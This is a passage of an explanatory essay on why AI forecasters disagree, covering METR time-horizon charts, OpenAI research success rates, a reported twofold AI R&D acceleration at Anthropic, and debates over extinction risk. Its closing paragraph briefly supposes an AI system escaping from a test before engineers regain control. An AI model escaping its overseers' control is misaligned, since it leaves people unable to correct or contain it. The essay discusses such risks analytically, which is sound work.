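In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed on a surprising number of predictions:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system may outscore the best human experts on most existing tests.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
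- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and people will still do most jobs at the start of that year.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet has.

They also agreed that strong AGI would be nothing like a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect companies to do so, while three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

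Ruth and Karl were in a similar position when they agreed about the next hundred tosses of a coin but not the next million. The comparison is loose, because the two groups didn't reach their agreement through a long series of observations. Still, if both groups give an event about the same probability, seeing it happen gives little reason to favour one group over the other.

At least one shared prediction may already be failing. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows.

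### METR's time horizons

The most widely discussed evidence about AI's progress is a chart from METR, the AI testing group. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

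| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR result, May 2026 | About 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | METR result, November 2026 | About a working week |

Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had trouble finding its upper limit. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

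*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's update of 20 November, with a new task set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same second-hand account.

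In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which a computer can check. They are closer to the work of a new freelancer than to that of an employee who knows the project, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that AI can do a week of anyone's job. AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

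METR tested this limit directly in the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What different readers take from the chart

The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph*. Forecasters who use it this way must judge that test tasks resemble real research closely enough for progress on the tests to predict progress in research. The resemblance need not be exact. If AI can handle test tasks 30 times as long as the real tasks it can handle, and this ratio stays constant, real research is only about five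 doublings behind, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

Some evidence supports a constant ratio. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of task, such as using a computer and driving a car, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that the 50% success standard is a low bar, that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that the chart covers only software. The required success rate makes a large difference to the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

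However, the stricter standard may only delay the same result. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. Todd says the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, up from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier, although METR changed its tasks in between. Marcus's objection about software is harder to answer with more software results, because it depends on a judgement about how similar other kinds of work are to software.

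Narayanan and Kapoor also expected high scores. They think most tests have poor construct validity, meaning the tests don't measure the ability people want to know about. A model could therefore beat every programmer on a programming test and still be unable to do a programmer's job. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree there is a gap between tests and work, but think it is smaller. They regard two of the task collections METR uses as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

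METR's tests seem comparable to the adult results in Ruth and Karl's drug trial, which couldn't settle how children would respond, though METR doesn't make this comparison itself. Witkin goes further and says we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace many workers. This seems too strong, since a model that failed even the clean tasks would be unlikely to manage the messy ones.

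### Results from real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal research tasks. He estimated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam also thinks the gap is growing.

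OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for long tasks in March and October. Fitting METR's type of curve to these rates gives a rough estimate of the implied time horizons.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
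| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. Someone judging AI by whether it can attempt long research tasks will therefore see much faster progress in these figures than someone judging it by whether people can rely on it. The last row is the least certain, because it extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table. OpenAI's researchers may also have given AI harder tasks as it improved, which would hide some of the progress.

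Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A forecaster who uses a single horizon for "research" has decided to treat such tasks as alike and average over them.

In mathematics, tests turned out to resemble real problems more closely than some people expected. Todd had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas, and gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems by the end of 2027. He now calls this estimate "woefully off". But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas METR's staff had to judge whether a new test was useful. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on such judgements.

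These workplace results should distinguish the two groups' views better than test scores do. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Kokotajlo's group had given a 20% chance to a gap of thirtyfold or more between tests and real research in late 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 60%. Finding such a gap would triple the odds on the normal-technology view. If both had given a 90% chance to a test horizon of at least a day, reaching that horizon would leave the odds unchanged. No one can calculate how much the odds would really change unless the two groups write down such probabilities in advance.

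### A twofold acceleration

Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In November 2026, METR published evidence on this after its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that number too. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

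The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a twofold acceleration puts the world several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He changed his mind only slightly because he had expected something like it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, so he should have changed his mind more.

Both groups had said in their joint statement that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". They didn't say whether doubling the speed would count as dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that METR's figure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that people still directed most of the research.

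Outsiders can also see only part of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says that most of what was most useful for the conclusions was removed. Outsiders who disagree about the report may therefore differ in how much they trust METR, as well as in their priors about AI.

### Does extinction have a reference class?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting frequency. In a 2024 blog essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

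They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and that the choice comes down to intuition even for car insurance. But using a different set of past drivers may change an insurer's estimate by perhaps 20%, whereas estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by factors of a hundred or more. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts. Physics also connects an asteroid's size to the frequency and energy of its impact, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

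A good record on ordinary questions cannot show that someone is good at estimating tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the outcomes, the first forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

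The number is so large partly because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than any person could answer. A large error would show up after fewer questions. Suppose someone gave a 25% chance to each of 20 independent events, and none of them happened. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that result would have been less than 1%. But those 20 events might still be too unlike extinction for her record to be evidence about her extinction forecast.

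When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 with a new introduction, they made clear that they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example. They worry that policymakers may mistake guesses about extinction for the results of a tested method.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid the judgement by refusing to put a number on it. An official who rejects a costly safety rule because the risk is "negligible" must think the risk is below some level, and giving a probability shows other people what that level is. She can also say how much a particular event, such as a serious cyberattack by an AI, would change her estimate. In a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, the blog's earlier name, Aryeh Englander added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary,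 either.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a wide range of risk estimates. This works well for cheap measures, such as reporting rules, but a very expensive measure may be worthwhile if the risk is 10% and absurd if it is one in a million. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that expert opinion may be the best evidence available, but recommends adding other ways of describing uncertainty.

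A personalist wouldn't object to a probability merely because it was subjective. But one expert's honest probability gives others no reason to adopt it unless they trust the expert's judgement or accept the expert's reasons. Savage never discussed the dispute over AI, but applying his position to it would allow forecasters to state probabilities of extinction and officials to ask them for reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to judge how similar AI is to earlier technologies, because they base their expectation that AI will spread slowly on those technologies.

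### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to sort disagreements about AI into types in *Why They Disagree*, first circulated in December 2025 and since revised. They studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, using two AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and a third to combine the results. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.

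The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find pairs of premises that couldn't both be true. They called a clash a "root" if it didn't depend on another clash. The table compares the roots with the premises in the arguments about extinction and jobs.

| Type | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
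| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about causes and what will happen, and seldom about values. Optimists and pessimists both think extinction would be terrible. In arguments about AI companions, guests also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure that the two topics differ.

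The study has several weaknesses. One interviewer chose the guests, and an argument from 2018 may be compared with one from 2026, so the speakers often had different evidence. The 9,182 comparisons about extinction came from only 193 conclusions, although Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals. Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted from summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but this didn't test whether the models had correctly identified and classified the clashes between arguments.

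The low share of disagreements rooted in facts is also less surprising because speakers often mention facts that nobody disputes, such as that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. We should therefore expect facts to appear in arguments more often than they cause disagreements.

More importantly for Hesse's question, the study has no category for similarity judgements. The AI researcher Yann LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI for ever, compares permanent safety to perpetual motion. The models classified this disagreement over analogies as causal, and a related one, about whether past success in countering new dangers applies to AI, as factual. Yet LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on all the facts about jet engines and still disagree about whether AI is like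 them. Many forecasts about jobs likewise depend on whether AI resembles earlier machines that destroyed some jobs and created others.

This reclassification of the clashes is an interpretation, and nobody has counted how many of the 12,761 roots about extinction would change category. But it affects how hopeful we should be that experts will come to agree. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people can update forecasts as evidence accumulates and narrow causal disagreements through research, but both are harder when people disagree about which cases the evidence covers.

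### Which of these questions can data settle?

The next table compares the conditions of the convergence theorems with the questions people ask about AI. It is only a rough guide because the theorems describe idealised learners.

| What helps opinions converge | Scores on AI tests | AI's success at real work | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar observations | Yes, with each new model | Some, mostly from AI companies | None |
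| Agreement on how probable each result is under each view | Largely | Partly | Very little |
| Results soon enough to act on | Within months | Within months or years | Perhaps only when it is too late |

New test scores meet the conditions fairly well, but the two groups already agree about most of them. How well AI does real work is probably the most useful question for bringing the groups together, because they expect different results and companies can measure it repeatedly. One such result might be a personal assistant that handles many tasks well without special setup. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if such an assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026.

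Nobody would be left to update on human extinction, so the available evidence is about other events, such as an AI system escaping from a test or engineers regaining control of one. LeCun could count each recovery as another case in which people learned to manage a new technology. Yampolskiy could reply that all these cases differ from the one he fears, because people survived to fix the problem.
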